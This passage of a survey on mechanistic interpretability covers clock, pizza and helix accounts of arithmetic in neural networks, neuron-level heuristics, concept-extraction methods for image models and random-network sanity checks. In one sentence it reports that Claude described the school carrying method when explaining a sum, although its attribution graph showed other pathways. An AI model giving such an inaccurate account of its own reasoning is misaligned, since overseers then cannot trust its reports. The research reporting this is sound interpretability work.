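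For n = 59, ρ = 0.9 and δ = 0.1, the right-hand side is 4.6, so five of the 29 possible frequencies are enough. Doubling n adds only about 0.6, so the number of frequencies a network needs grows with the logarithm of n, as the number of factors does in the exact theorem.

The researchers tested this on networks with one to four layers, with and without attention, for prime and composite n. The sum of a wave in a and a wave in b fitted nearly every first-layer neuron well, and in most settings the researchers could replace the neurons with the fitted waves without losing accuracy. The number of frequencies did grow logarithmically. For n = 66, which has the factors 2, 3 and 11, all the designs favoured frequencies that give exact cosets. But for composite n, networks often learned only one such frequency along with others that fit no factor, so they weren't carrying out the exact theorem.

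The exception is a network with a single hidden layer and no learned representation of its inputs, which uses all the available frequencies (29 for n = 59). Adding a layer or a learned representation cuts the number sharply, and McCracken and colleagues don't know why.

### A pizza inside the clock

Later in 2025, a group that included several of the same researchers argued in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025) that the clock doesn't occur in these networks at all. They studied all the first-layer neurons that share a frequency together. They applied principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which data vary most, to a "clock" model and a "pizza" model that Zhong and others had published. In both models, two directions explained over 99% of the variance, and the points filled the disc that averaging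 produces. Neurons in both were also most active when a was close to b, which Zhong and others had treated as the distinguishing feature of a pizza.

A third design, which received the representations of a and b concatenated instead of added, needed four directions that each explained about 25%. Its points formed a torus, with separate circles for a and b.

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also prove that the clock can't arise under their assumptions, but this adds little because one of those assumptions already excludes it. They assume that each neuron's input is a wave in a plus a wave in b, and the clock needs a wave in a + b, which can't be written as such a sum. The main evidence is the measurements, which concern the first layer of neurons. McCracken and colleagues found waves in a + b in later layers of deeper networks with attention. A network can therefore add angles over its whole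 computation without doing so at the stage where the clock account placed the multiplication.

The torus, the disc and the circle pass the refinement test as descriptions of a pair of numbers. For n = 59, the torus has a separate point for each of the 3,481 ordered pairs. Adding its two circles gives the disc, which has 1,770 points because it doesn't distinguish a + b from b + a. Doubling the angle and discarding the distance from the centre gives the clock's circle, which has 59 points. But this nesting doesn't reconcile the clock and pizza accounts, because two descriptions can nest while the claims that a layer holds one or the other contradict each other. A layer that held only the circle would contain no information about the gap between a and b, and the measured layers do contain it.

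### Coarser or only vaguer?

McCracken and colleagues compare their shared account to breadth-first search, a standard method for exploring a network of links. Programmers can implement this method with different data structures. A good coarse explanation like this omits details that vary between cases but still makes claims that could be false.

Some of their claims meet this standard. If the number of frequencies had grown in proportion to n in the deeper networks, that would have been evidence against the theory. The theory also predicts a preference for exact cosets at n = 66, which neither the clock nor the pizza account does. A network that had memorised its 3,481 sums one by one would presumably not have just a few frequencies.

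The claim that neurons are active on approximate cosets is much weaker. An approximate coset is any unbroken run of the numbers after they are reordered so that each step moves the wave forward by 1/n of a turn. Any single-frequency wave is positive on exactly one such run, so the wave fits already imply the claim.

The shared account also doesn't predict whether the signal depends on the gap between a and b, which is the main difference between the clock and pizza accounts. It unites them partly by leaving this question out, although the question was answered in favour of the pizza account, at least for the published models. The shared account is therefore a coarser explanation of how many frequencies networks use, but its description of how they combine two numbers is merely vaguer.

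### Numbers on a helix

The clock reappeared in explanations of language models. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, mainly in GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters. They found that they could approximate the activation for a number a by a fixed linear combination of nine quantities:

a, and cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100.

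With a single period T, these quantities trace a helix, which circles round while moving along a line. The researchers also call the version with four periods a helix. To add 36 and 59 on the circle with period 10, one goes six-tenths of a turn and then nine-tenths, which ends halfway round at 5, the last digit of 95. On the circle with period 100, the two numbers add up to 0.95 of a turn. This circle alone would identify 95 among the numbers below 100, but neighbouring numbers on it are only 3.6° apart, compared with 36° on the circle with period 10, so a small error would give 94 or 96.

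To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark ran the model on a sum with the wrong first number. They then replaced the activation at that number's position with the helix's version of the right number, and measured how much the logit of the right answer rose. At the best layer for each method, the logit rose by 7.21 with the helix and 8.34 with the real activation, so the helix recovered 86% of the effect. The rise was 6.13 with the first nine principal components and 3.09 with a polynomial.

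At the last position, where the model produces its answer, they used a helix for the sum a + b. At some layers, this nine-parameter fit preserved the answer better than a 27-dimensional PCA. The helix can't have reconstructed the activations better, because PCA by definition leaves the smallest squared error of any linear method with up to 27 dimensions. PCA is therefore closer to the frontier if the target is the activation, and the helix is closer if the target is the answer. The helix is also more economical than the comparison of 9 with 27 suggests, because all nine of its quantities can be calculated from a + b, while PCA needs 27 numbers measured from each activation.

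In GPT-J, attention heads, mostly in layers 9–14, copy the two helices to the last position. Blocks of neurons in layers 14–18 combine them into a helix for the sum, and later blocks turn that helix into an answer. With all but about 1% of the neurons ablated, the model still got 80% of the test sums right. When the researchers replaced the inputs of the remaining neurons with waves fitted in a, b and a + b, the model kept roughly 75% of that performance. The account also fits GPT-J's mistakes, since more than 70% of its wrong numerical answers were off by exactly 10, as one would expect if the last digit has its own circle.

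Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the central step, which is how the neurons build the helix for the sum. They cite work by Yip and others (2024) in which small pizza networks double their angles by a form of numerical integration. They also found that the helix for the sum had less effect in Llama 3.1 8B. In GPT-J, PCA did better than the helix on division, multiplication by 1.5 and a simple equation.

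### A bag of heuristics

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, reached a very different conclusion by looking at individual neurons. They studied addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, mainly in Llama 3 8B, with numbers up to 1,000. They first found a circuit of a few attention heads and most of the blocks of neurons. Its faithfulness averaged 0.96 over the four operations. Faithfulness here is the right answer's logit as a share of the highest logit, so this doesn't mean that the circuit got 96% of the problems right.

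They then ranked the neurons in the second half of the model by their effect on the answer. About 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough for high faithfulness. Many of these neurons had simple activity patterns. One was highly active on subtractions whose result was between 150 and 180, such as 226 − 68, and it raised the logits of numbers in that range. Others responded to the last digit of a number, to its remainder, or to two identical numbers. Many neurons each raise the logit of the right answer slightly, and no single neuron determines the answer.

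An algorithm compared the problems that most activated each neuron with the problems covered by each heuristic, and assigned the heuristic to the neuron if the overlap exceeded 0.6. It classified 91% of the top 3,200 neurons for each operation. Nikankin and colleagues conclude that the model uses an unordered "bag of heuristics" rather than a robust algorithm or memorised answers. They regard the periodic features that others had reported as only part of a more complex mechanism.

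*Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (Naganna, Sijan and Kalita, 2026) found that three Llama models use many of the same neurons when a sum appears as symbols, a word problem or Python code. If a model got a problem right in one format and wrong in another, copying the shared neurons' activity from the successful run usually corrected the answer, and did so in over 97% of cases for addition and subtraction. This supports the idea that the neurons are important, but it doesn't show how they work. They lie in layers that help produce the answer, so copying their activity may simply copy the answer.

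### 36 + 59 in Claude

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced the same sum in Anthropic's 2024 model Claude 3.5 Haiku. They replaced the model's neurons with a transcoder of 30 million latents and mapped the latents' contributions to the answer in what they call an attribution graph.

The graph for 36 + 59 has two main pathways. One estimates the total, starting from latents for the approximate size of each number and ending at a latent for sums near 92. The other finds the last digit. A latent for numbers ending in 9 feeds a latent for "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9", which works like an entry in an addition table and leads to a latent for sums ending in 5. The estimate can be off by several units without causing a mistake, because 95 is the only number within five of 92 that ends in 5.

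The table entry was also active in text that only implied an addition, such as a citation where the publication year follows from the journal's founding year and volume number. When the researchers swapped it for the entry "9 plus 9", the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998, which matches the last digit expected from the graph. When they asked Claude how it had got 95, it described the school method of carrying the one, although the graph for that conversation showed the same latents as before.

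Lindsey and colleagues do not quantify how much of Claude's addition these pathways explain. They say that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even the successful graphs show only a small part of the mechanism.

### Do the accounts compete?

Each account rests mainly on a different model, and the units and the range of numbers differ too.

| | Helix | Bag of heuristics | Attribution graph |
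|---|---|---|---|
| Main model | GPT-J | Llama 3 8B | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
| Other models | Pythia-6.9B, Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3 70B, Pythia-6.9B, GPT-J | none |
| Numbers | 0–99 | up to 1,000 | 0–99 |
| Units | activations, then neurons | neurons | transcoder latents |

The attribution graph can't directly contradict the other two accounts, since nobody has published a helix fit or a classification of neurons for Claude. The helix and heuristics accounts both cover GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, at the same position and in similar layers, so they could conflict there. Kantamneni and Tegmark doubt that their helix account fully covers Llama, partly because Nikankin and colleagues found neurons in Llama 3 8B with patterns that Kantamneni and Tegmark hadn't seen in GPT-J.

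Some of the heuristics look like the helix seen one neuron at a time. A neuron that follows a wave with period 10 and peaks at sums ending in 5 would match the heuristic "the result ends in 5". The attribution graph's last-digit pathway has the same function as the circle with period 10, since both combine last digits of 6 and 9 to get a last digit of 5.

The neuron for results between 150 and 180 is harder to explain with the helix. The periods 2, 5, 10 and 100 all divide 100, so every wave in the helix repeats every 100 numbers. A neuron that followed these waves would be as active for results between 50 and 80, and between 250 and 280, as for results between 150 and 180. The straight-line part of the helix could suppress activity in one of those other ranges, but it would increase it in the other. If the neuron is active only between 150 and 180, the helix in its published form can't produce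 it. Kantamneni and Tegmark didn't claim it could, because they fitted the helix to numbers below 100 and noticed that GPT-J's activations change abruptly at 100.

The accounts could also describe separate mechanisms that operate together. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, argue that language models generally combine principled mechanisms with cruder heuristics. Each account would then be true but incomplete, missing a separate mechanism rather than detail that a lower λ would add to the same explanation.

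### Twenty-eight neurons in Llama

In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) give the best evidence that the helix and the heuristics can both hold. They asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as "What month is six months after August?" The model computes 6 + 8 = 14 and then converts 14 to February, even though it represents the months on a circle of twelve and the clock account suggests it would add on that circle.

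To show this, the researchers located the part of the activation that holds the sum, using a method based on causal abstraction, a theory of when a network implements a simpler algorithm. Copying that part from "6 + 8 =" into a question about months made the model answer "February" about as reliably as it normally answers such questions. Copying in the other direction produced the expected sum, or that sum plus 100, in over 60% of cases. The researchers found the circle of twelve at the month's own position, but couldn't reliably find it at the last position until layers 22–25, well after layer 18 had combined the two inputs. Someone who probed only the month's position could easily have inferred the wrong algorithm.

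Feucht and colleagues then found 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2% of the layer, that write to the part of the activation holding the sum. Ablating them reduced accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%. Ablating all the layer's other neurons reduced it only to 86%.

Individually, these neurons look like heuristics. One is active when an even and an odd number make an odd sum, and another responds to inputs ten apart, such as 06:00 and 16:00. But together they produce the circles, because they fall into clusters with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, and each cluster writes to the circle with the same period. For 18 + 4, the outputs of the period-10 neurons add up to an arrow that points to 2, the last digit of 22.

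So in this layer, merging the neurons in a cluster gives a point on a circle, and the refinement test succeeds. The result covers one layer of one model, and the researchers selected neurons by what the neurons write, not by Nikankin and colleagues' classification. They also think they missed neurons with long periods, because most of the remaining errors came from sums of two large numbers. Heuristics about ranges might contribute most to those sums.

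Probes point to the same part of the network but don't identify the method. Yan (2025), in *Addition in Four Movements*, trained probes on Llama 3 8B Instruct that could read both the sum and the carries almost perfectly by about layer 19. This is consistent with the school method, but if a layer represents the last digits of the sum and of the two numbers, a probe may be able to read the carry whether or not the model uses it. Adding the last digits produces a carry exactly when the last digit of the sum is smaller than that of either number, as in 6 + 9 = 15, where 5 is smaller than both 6 and 9.

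### Comparing 110 cm with 1.2 m

Exact and heuristic accounts can also differ in how finely they treat the same quantities. In *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026) asked models which of two quantities is larger. The exact method converts both to one unit. The heuristic alternative compares the numbers and the units separately, then combines the results. For 110 cm and 1.2 m, the number 110 exceeds 1.2 by 1.96 on a base-10 logarithmic scale, while a metre exceeds a centimetre by 2, so 1.2 m is longer by 0.04 on that scale.

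If the model keeps the exact value of each difference, this alternative always gives the right answer, because adding the two differences is the same calculation in another order. It becomes a heuristic only when the model represents the differences coarsely, for example by recording which number is larger but not by how much. How finely to grade the differences is a question of resolution.

Sasaki and colleagues tested which version best describes the models by using each to predict a model's preference between the two answers. The table gives the share of variance each version explained for Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model, on metric lengths. Close comparisons are those with a total between −0.2 and 0.2.

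| Information used to predict the preference | All comparisons | Close comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Exact total | 69.0% | 2.2% |
| Both differences, full values | 71.2% | 6.3% |
| Both differences, direction only | 81.7% | 76.3% |

The exact total fails on close comparisons partly because it hardly varies across them, so it can't explain much variance. But the coarse description also does better than the exact total across all comparisons. A description that keeps the full values is longer and less accurate, so it fails the frontier test. However, the prediction had to be a weighted sum, and a more flexible formula could have turned the full values into directions.

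The researchers also intervened on the activations. Replacing the parts that represent the two differences changed the answer as intended more often than replacing the parts that represent the converted quantities. The latter still worked better than chance, so the model seems to represent converted quantities to some extent. The intended answers came from the full values of the differences, so the interventions support the idea that the model compares numbers with numbers and units with units, but not that it does so coarsely, and the evidence for coarseness comes from the predictions.

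### From waves to heuristics and back

None of this work derives Nikankin and colleagues' heuristics from the helix, or the helix from the heuristics. Kantamneni and Tegmark come closest to deriving the heuristics by fitting waves with 27 parameters per neuron, but they didn't check whether the fitted waves would receive the same heuristic labels as the real neurons. Feucht and colleagues come closest to deriving the helix when they add up neurons to get a circle.

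Describing a neuron with a label instead of a wave loses information that can matter. A neuron that follows a wave with period 10 and peaks at sums ending in 5 is still at 81% of its peak for sums ending in 4 or 6. The label "the result ends in 5" omits this overlap, which helps explain why a model would need neurons for odd and even sums, since they separate 5 from both neighbours. When Feucht and colleagues ablated the two neurons with period 2, probability did shift from the right answer to neighbouring numbers of the wrong parity.

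For a single neuron, the heuristic label is the coarser explanation, since a few words replace 27 fitted numbers. For the two accounts as a whole, which is coarser depends on whether we count units or bits, as it did for linear and k-sparse probes. The helix has fewer units, nine directions against 3,200 labelled neurons for each operation. But each direction is a list of 4,096 numbers, so at 7 bits per number the nine directions take about 258,000 bits. Naming 3,200 of the 458,752 neurons in Llama 3 8B takes about 60,000 bits, and the labels would have to average more than 60 bits each to make up the difference.

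## Concept-based explanations of image models

There is no agreed list of which concepts an image classifier should use to recognize a chain saw in a photograph. Concept-based explanations provide such lists. In one family of methods the user names the concepts in advance, and in the other an algorithm finds them in the model's activations.

### Two lists for one prediction

TCAV, which counts how often a small step along a concept's direction raises the score of a class, belongs to the first family. The method for computing the direction seems to matter little, and which concepts the user thinks to test matters more. *Concept activation vectors* (2025) shows that several methods for computing the direction are equivalent under certain conditions, chiefly that the user supplies as many pictures without the concept as with it. *FastCAV* (2025) compared a faster method with the usual classifier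 and found similar TCAV scores (0.78 and 0.73) for the most salient concepts.

*Sparks of Explainability* (Fel, 2024) gives an example from the other family, a method called CRAFT. CRAFT takes crops of the pictures that a model assigns to one class and looks for directions that recur in the model's activations on those crops. A person then names each direction by looking at the crops that match it best. For the class "chain saw" in ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, CRAFT found six concepts, which seemed to be the engine, the blade, a human head, vegetation, jeans and a tree trunk.

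A TCAV user would probably test the blade and the engine, and might never think of jeans. The user's list is the longer one with some items left out, so the two don't contradict each other. But a resolution parameter would drop the items that matter least to the model, whereas the user leaves out the ones that seem least likely, which may include the cause of a strange mistake. ResNet-50, an ImageNet classifier, labelled a photograph of an astronaut on the Moon as a shovel. CRAFT traced the error to dirt, which is common in pictures of shovels, and ski pants, which people wear to clear snow.

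### Dictionary learning under different constraints

Discovery methods can also disagree with one another. ACE sorts the activations of image segments into clusters, CRAFT and ICE use non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF), and other methods use PCA or sparse autoencoders. Fel, Boutin and colleagues (2023), in *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation*, showed that all of these are forms of dictionary learning, a result that Fel's thesis later brought together with CRAFT. Each method minimises

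‖A − UVᵀ‖²,

where each row of A is the activation for one picture, each column of V is the direction of one concept, and each row of U lists the concepts' strengths in one picture. The methods differ in their constraints. K-means, the clustering algorithm behind ACE, allows each picture only one concept. PCA requires the directions to be perpendicular, and NMF forbids negative numbers in U and V. A sparse autoencoder computes U with a network and limits how many strengths can differ from zero.

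Fel and colleagues compared three of the methods on ten ImageNet classes. These are the results for the last layer of ResNet-50 before the output:

| Method | Relative error | Strengths equal to zero | Change in concepts between subsets of the pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | 0.54 | 0% | 0.38 |
| NMF | 0.57 | 44% | 0.14 |
| K-means | 0.66 | 95% | 0.08 |

The error falls as more concepts are active, as it would with a single resolution parameter. However, the constraints can change the concepts even when there is no error to trade off.

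Suppose the activation for a chain-saw picture consists of two numbers, one for a blade and one for jeans, each 1 if present and 0 if absent. A third of the pictures show only the blade, a third only jeans, and a third both. The model's chain-saw score is 2 × blade + jeans. With three clusters for K-means and two directions for the others, the methods give these explanations:

| Method | Concepts | Contributions when both are present | Contributions when only the blade is present |
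|---|---|---|---|
| K-means | "blade alone", "jeans alone", "blade with jeans" | 3 from "blade with jeans" | 2 from "blade alone" |
| NMF | "blade", "jeans" | 2 and 1 | 2 and 0 |
| PCA | "blade plus jeans", "blade minus jeans" | 3 and 0 | 1.5 and 0.5 |

K-means, NMF and PCA all reconstruct every activation exactly. Each identifies which of the three kinds of picture was shown, so each carries log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. The explanations therefore have the same Shannon rate and distortion but name different concepts, so they fail the equal-resolution test. Counting active concepts instead of bits gives averages of 1 for K-means, 1.33 for NMF and 1.67 for PCA. Merging two of the K-means clusters recovers "blade", but merging or dropping clusters never produces "blade minus jeans".

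Two people with the same dictionary can still rank different concepts first, because finding concepts and ranking them are separate steps. TCAV ranks by the gradient, which is 2 for the blade and 1 for jeans in every picture, so it puts the blade first even in a picture that shows only jeans. For that picture, removing each concept in turn gives 0 for the blade and 1 for jeans. Fel and colleagues prove that, in the layer before the output, removal and three other rules give the best possible ranking for tests that delete or insert concepts one at a time, but the plain gradient is not among those rules.

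A concept can also help reconstruct an activation without mattering to the prediction, as with Fel and colleagues' example of grass in pictures of St Bernards. *FACE* (2025) addresses this by using the model's predictions to guide concept extraction, which changes the fidelity target rather than the resolution.

CRAFT has something like a resolution parameter. If a concept is hard to understand, the user can take the 10% of crops where it is strongest and repeat the factorisation at an earlier layer, which gives sub-concepts. Participants in Fel's experiments found these more coherent. But this step changes the layer and the set of crops as well as the amount of detail, so the sub-concepts won't necessarily combine to give the original concept.

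### What completeness guarantees

Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees*, describe both families in one notation. They split a model into two parts, f(x) = g(h(x)), where h turns the picture x into an activation and g turns the activation into an output. A concept is a function that gives each picture a number from 0 (absent) to 1 (present). A concept extractor estimates this number from the activation z in two steps:

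e(z) = σ(π(z)).

The probe π computes a representation of the concept, and σ converts that representation into a number from 0 to 1. A probe here need not be a trained classifier. In TCAV, π(z) is the weighted sum w·z + β, and σ gives 1 if the sum is positive and 0 otherwise. In ICE, π gives a map of the concept's strength across the image.

For discovered concepts, the probes together form an encoder E, and a decoder D rebuilds the activation. Feeding the rebuilt activation to g gives a second model, f_A(x) = g(D(E(h(x)))). Kůr and colleagues then define three errors, each a root mean square over the pictures:

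- The reconstruction error (RE) is the difference between the activation and its rebuilt version.
- The fidelity error (FE) is the difference between the outputs of f and f_A.
- The model completeness error (MCE) is the smallest error that any function of the concepts could achieve in predicting f's outputs.

The concepts are complete if the last of these is zero. The main theorem is

MCE ≤ FE ≤ L × RE,

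where L is the most that g can magnify a difference between two activations. The right-hand inequality follows from the definition of L. The left-hand one holds because f_A is itself a function of the concepts, so the best such function can't do worse.

This links two fidelity targets, since concepts that reconstruct the activation well must also preserve the output reasonably well if L is small. But concepts that preserve the output can still reconstruct the activation poorly. In the three-bit example, reporting only c gives a completeness error of zero but leaves nearly all the reconstruction error.

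Completeness also does not limit how strange the concepts can be. If an encoder gave every picture in a test set its own serial number, that single "concept" would be complete, because some function could look up the right output for each number.

Kůr and colleagues prove a similar result for contributions, which are complete if they and a baseline add up to the model's output. When D and g are both linear apart from a constant, three common rules (adding a concept, removing it, and multiplying its strength by the gradient) give the same contributions, which add up exactly to the output of f_A. More than one list can be complete. All three lists in the chain-saw table are, because every row adds up to 3 when both things are present and to 2 when only the blade is. The user still has to choose the constraint, the layer, the number of concepts and the pictures. The theorems don't cover what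 the concepts mean, and they don't apply to TCAV, which has no decoder.

In tests on ResNet-50 with five discovery methods, the fidelity error was about a quarter of its upper bound just before the final layer and about a tenth of it one stage earlier. Most of the reconstruction error lay in directions that have little effect on the final layer's output. With a nonlinear decoder, the upper bound on the error in the contributions was roughly 250 to 700 times the actual error, which is too loose to be very useful in practice.

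### Which words a label may use

Naming a concept also requires choosing a vocabulary. La Rosa and Gilpin (2025), in *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment*, label a neuron with a short logical formula, such as "(cat and white) or dog". An algorithm looks for the formula of up to three concepts whose regions in the pictures best match the regions where the neuron is active. The score is intersection over union (IoU), the area where the two sets of regions overlap divided by the total area they cover. A separate model marks the regions for any words the user supplies, so the user can change the vocabulary while keeping the neuron and the pictures fixed.

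Researchers labelled one neuron in a bird classifier with three vocabularies. One contained species, shapes and colours, another contained bird parts, and the third combined them. The combined vocabulary gave the highest score, as expected from a wider choice of labels. The two separate vocabularies showed that the neuron responds both to certain birds and to certain bird parts, but a formula of three concepts may be too short to include both. The difference is mostly one of level of detail, because a longer formula could include both sets of labels.

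Granularity explains less of the disagreement in La Rosa and Gilpin's larger comparison. For a scene-recognition model, they compared labels based on human annotations with labels based on the automatic regions. At the neurons' highest activations, the two sets shared only 56% of their labels. One neuron was labelled "CD player" in one set and "video player" in the other, a conflict that disappears if both become "media player". Merging words into broader categories in this way, using the WordNet dictionary, accounted for 4% of all concepts. La Rosa and Gilpin add another 8% for mismatched concepts that appeared together in more than three quarters of the relevant pictures. Counting these as differences in granularity is generous, since one of their examples is "traffic light" and "road", and neither is a coarser name for the other. A further 36% of concepts differed for other reasons. Granularity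 therefore explains at most a quarter of the mismatches, and perhaps as few as a twelfth would pass the refinement test.

Some labels were poor because the vocabulary lacked the right word. One neuron was labeled "trade name", with an IoU of 0.093, because there was no word for a shop window. Adding the missing words produced a better match. Changing the length of the formula could not have done this with the old vocabulary.

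The choice of pictures can distort the labels more. When La Rosa and Gilpin tested the bird classifier on annotated pictures of everyday scenes, one of its neurons matched "pool table" with an IoU of 0.328, while suitable labels on bird pictures averaged 0.077 at the highest activations. In a study with 100 participants, the labels from everyday scenes scored 1.51 out of 5 for relevance, compared with 4.30 for those from bird pictures.

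### One lawn, several latents

Many image models divide a picture into small squares, called patches, and compute an activation for each. Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues (2026), in *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts*, argue that ordinary SAEs break concepts into pieces because they treat the patches as independent. A latent for grass may fail to activate on some patches in the middle of a lawn, or neighbouring patches of the lawn may activate different latents.

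An SAE's loss is a sum over patches, so shuffling the patches of a picture leaves the loss unchanged. Minimising this loss assumes that the latents in one patch carry no information about the latents in neighbouring patches. Real pictures violate this assumption, since grass usually lies next to more grass. The activations of DINOv2, a widely used image model, also violate it, because a patch's neighbours predict its activation better than random patches from the same picture do.

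This is a prior assumption of the method, not a difference in level of detail. Shuffling the patches doesn't change the loss at any value of λ, so no λ gives a connected region a lower loss than the same number of scattered patches. This also differs from the feature splitting caused by widening a dictionary, because it can happen at a fixed width.

The proposed remedy, Spatial-SAE, splits each patch's strengths into a smooth part and a local part. The loss penalises differences between neighbouring patches in the smooth part, while the local part captures edges and small objects. The researchers compared it with a TopK SAE of the same width and sparsity on DINOv2. For each labelled object class, they divided the F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of the latent that detected it best by the F1 score of a linear probe. The average was 57.5% for the TopK SAE and 65.4% for Spatial-SAE.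 A measure of how well the latents follow the boundaries of labelled regions also rose, from 15.5 to 25.9.

Spatial-SAE reconstructed the activations less accurately, especially their finest spatial detail. It had the same sparsity, though, and a coarser explanation should be shorter, so a difference in resolution alone does not seem to account for the result. Spatial-SAE is further from the frontier when judged by its error on activations, but it matches the labelled regions better. On artificial data, three of the four SAE designs showed the same pattern, which fits the trade-off Mencattini and colleagues described in their earlier paper. With the fourth, JumpReLU, the spatial version was better at both detecting the known concepts and reconstructing the data in all 300 settings.

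The evaluation on real pictures somewhat favours Spatial-SAE, because the method assumes that concepts form connected regions, and the regions people label are mostly connected. A better match with these regions doesn't show that DINOv2 itself uses the concepts in this form.

### The shape of a concept

The design of an SAE's encoder also limits which concepts it can isolate. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana et al., 2025) works out which activations can make a latent active under each design. In ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs, a latent is active on one side of a flat boundary, so it can isolate a concept only if such a boundary separates that concept from the others. TopK SAEs rely on concepts differing in angle and all needing the same number of latents.

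Suppose three concepts lie along one direction, at 1, 2 and 3. A latent with a flat boundary can isolate 1 or 3, but if it is active at 2, it is also active at 1 or 3. Hindupur and colleagues ran a similar test with clusters of points in two dimensions. ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs perfectly detected a cluster that a flat boundary could isolate, but on one that it couldn't, their F1 score never exceeded 0.5 at any sparsity tested. The researchers' own design, SpaDE, measures an activation's distance from a set of learned points, and it scored 1 on both clusters. SpaDE also makes an assumption, that distance separates concepts, and it sometimes split one cluster in two.

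These failures come from the encoder's assumptions, since changing the sparsity didn't remove them. In another of their tests, five artificial concepts varied over 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126 dimensions, and a TopK SAE explained 80% of a concept's variance only when k was larger than that concept's number of dimensions. For each concept, k therefore works as a resolution parameter. But the same k applies to every input, so a value high enough for the largest concept allows over 126 latents for one that varies in only six dimensions.

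Dictionaries can also differ in how they describe a concept's shape, such as the circle of months that researchers found in Llama. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) distinguishes dictionaries that represent concepts as directions from those that represent them as points. With directions, a few latents span the plane containing the circle, while with points, the latents are landmarks around the circle, perhaps one for each month. Adding landmarks traces the circle in finer detail but doesn't turn them into directions that span the plane.

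## Explanations found in networks with random weights

Researchers can check whether an explanation describes something a network has learned by applying the same method to a copy of the network with random weights. The copy has learned nothing, so if the method returns an equally convincing explanation for it, the explanation of the trained network may be wrong at every resolution.

Méloux and colleagues collect such cases in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. The standard analysis tested many spots in the salmon's brain without correcting for the number of tests, and found some whose activity seemed to predict the emotional situations. At the usual 5% threshold, 10,000 tests on pure noise give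 about 500 false positives.

Most families of interpretability methods have produced plausible-looking explanations of networks with random weights. Méloux and colleagues cite Adebayo and others (2018), who randomised the weights of image classifiers and found that maps of the supposedly important pixels could still look plausible. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tried every possible circuit in tiny networks and found many that reproduced the same behaviour perfectly. According to the salmon paper, this happens in random networks too.

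### Probes on a hundred random networks

Correcting for the number of tests removes the simplest false positives. It doesn't remove an effect that is much larger than chance but just as large in a random network. To look for such effects, Méloux and colleagues trained probes on BERT, an older language model, and on 100 copies of it with random weights. They then calculated

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high as the trained one) / (1 + number of random networks).

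If none of the 100 random networks matches the trained one, p is 1/101, or about 0.01.

The probes were first tested on telling positive film reviews from negative ones, using 1,000 examples. Probes on every layer of the trained model did far better than guessing, but the test could not distinguish them from probes on the random networks at any layer. The trained model's advantage did grow in later layers, and the result doesn't prove that training added nothing. When the task was to identify parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers beat those on the random networks, and by much less than they beat a simple baseline.

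A random network can score well because it still gives each word its own fixed list of numbers. Averaging those lists over a review preserves a rough record of which words the review contains, so a probe can learn to associate "terrible" with negative reviews even though the network has computed nothing about sentiment.

In another experiment, the probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from their names, a task other researchers had used to look for a "world model" inside language models. Méloux and colleagues randomised the layers of Pythia-160M but kept its trained embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens as they enter the model. A probe on the embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variance in the coordinates, and passing the embeddings through random layers lowered this to about 38%. The trained layers did better than the random ones by about 25 standard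 deviations, so the model does seem to build some representation of space, but much of what a probe finds in its later layers was already in the embeddings.

### Dictionaries for random language models

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) ran the same kind of check on sparse dictionaries. They trained TopK SAEs with 32 active latents on Pythia transformer language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on several randomised versions of each. One version replaced every weight matrix with random numbers of the same mean and variance. Another did the same but kept the trained embeddings, and a third used the model's weights from before training.

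As a control, they also fed the trained model new random noise at every token, so a repeated word produced a different input each time. They scored 100 latents per dictionary by how well a language model's descriptions of the latents predicted which tokens activated them.

In the largest model, the scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. The scores overlapped less in small models, which fits the earlier finding by Bricken and colleagues that such scores could separate a trained one-layer model from a random one. The paper reports the scores only as curves, so the size of the remaining gaps is hard to judge.

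Heap and colleagues did find that latents in the random networks tended to be active on one or a few tokens, such as "papers" or "small", at every layer. In the trained model, latents in later layers were active on a wider range of tokens, and descriptions still predicted the activity of some of these latents well. An average score doesn't show this difference, because a latent that responds to one word is very easy to describe and so also scores well.

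*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* reverses the design by using a trained language model and randomizing parts of the dictionary. In one version, the latents' directions stayed at their random initial values and only the encoder was trained. In another, the encoder stayed random. In a third, "soft-frozen" version, the directions could move but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their initial values. On Gemma-2 2B, soft-frozen dictionaries scored 0.88 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones, and did about as well at editing facts.

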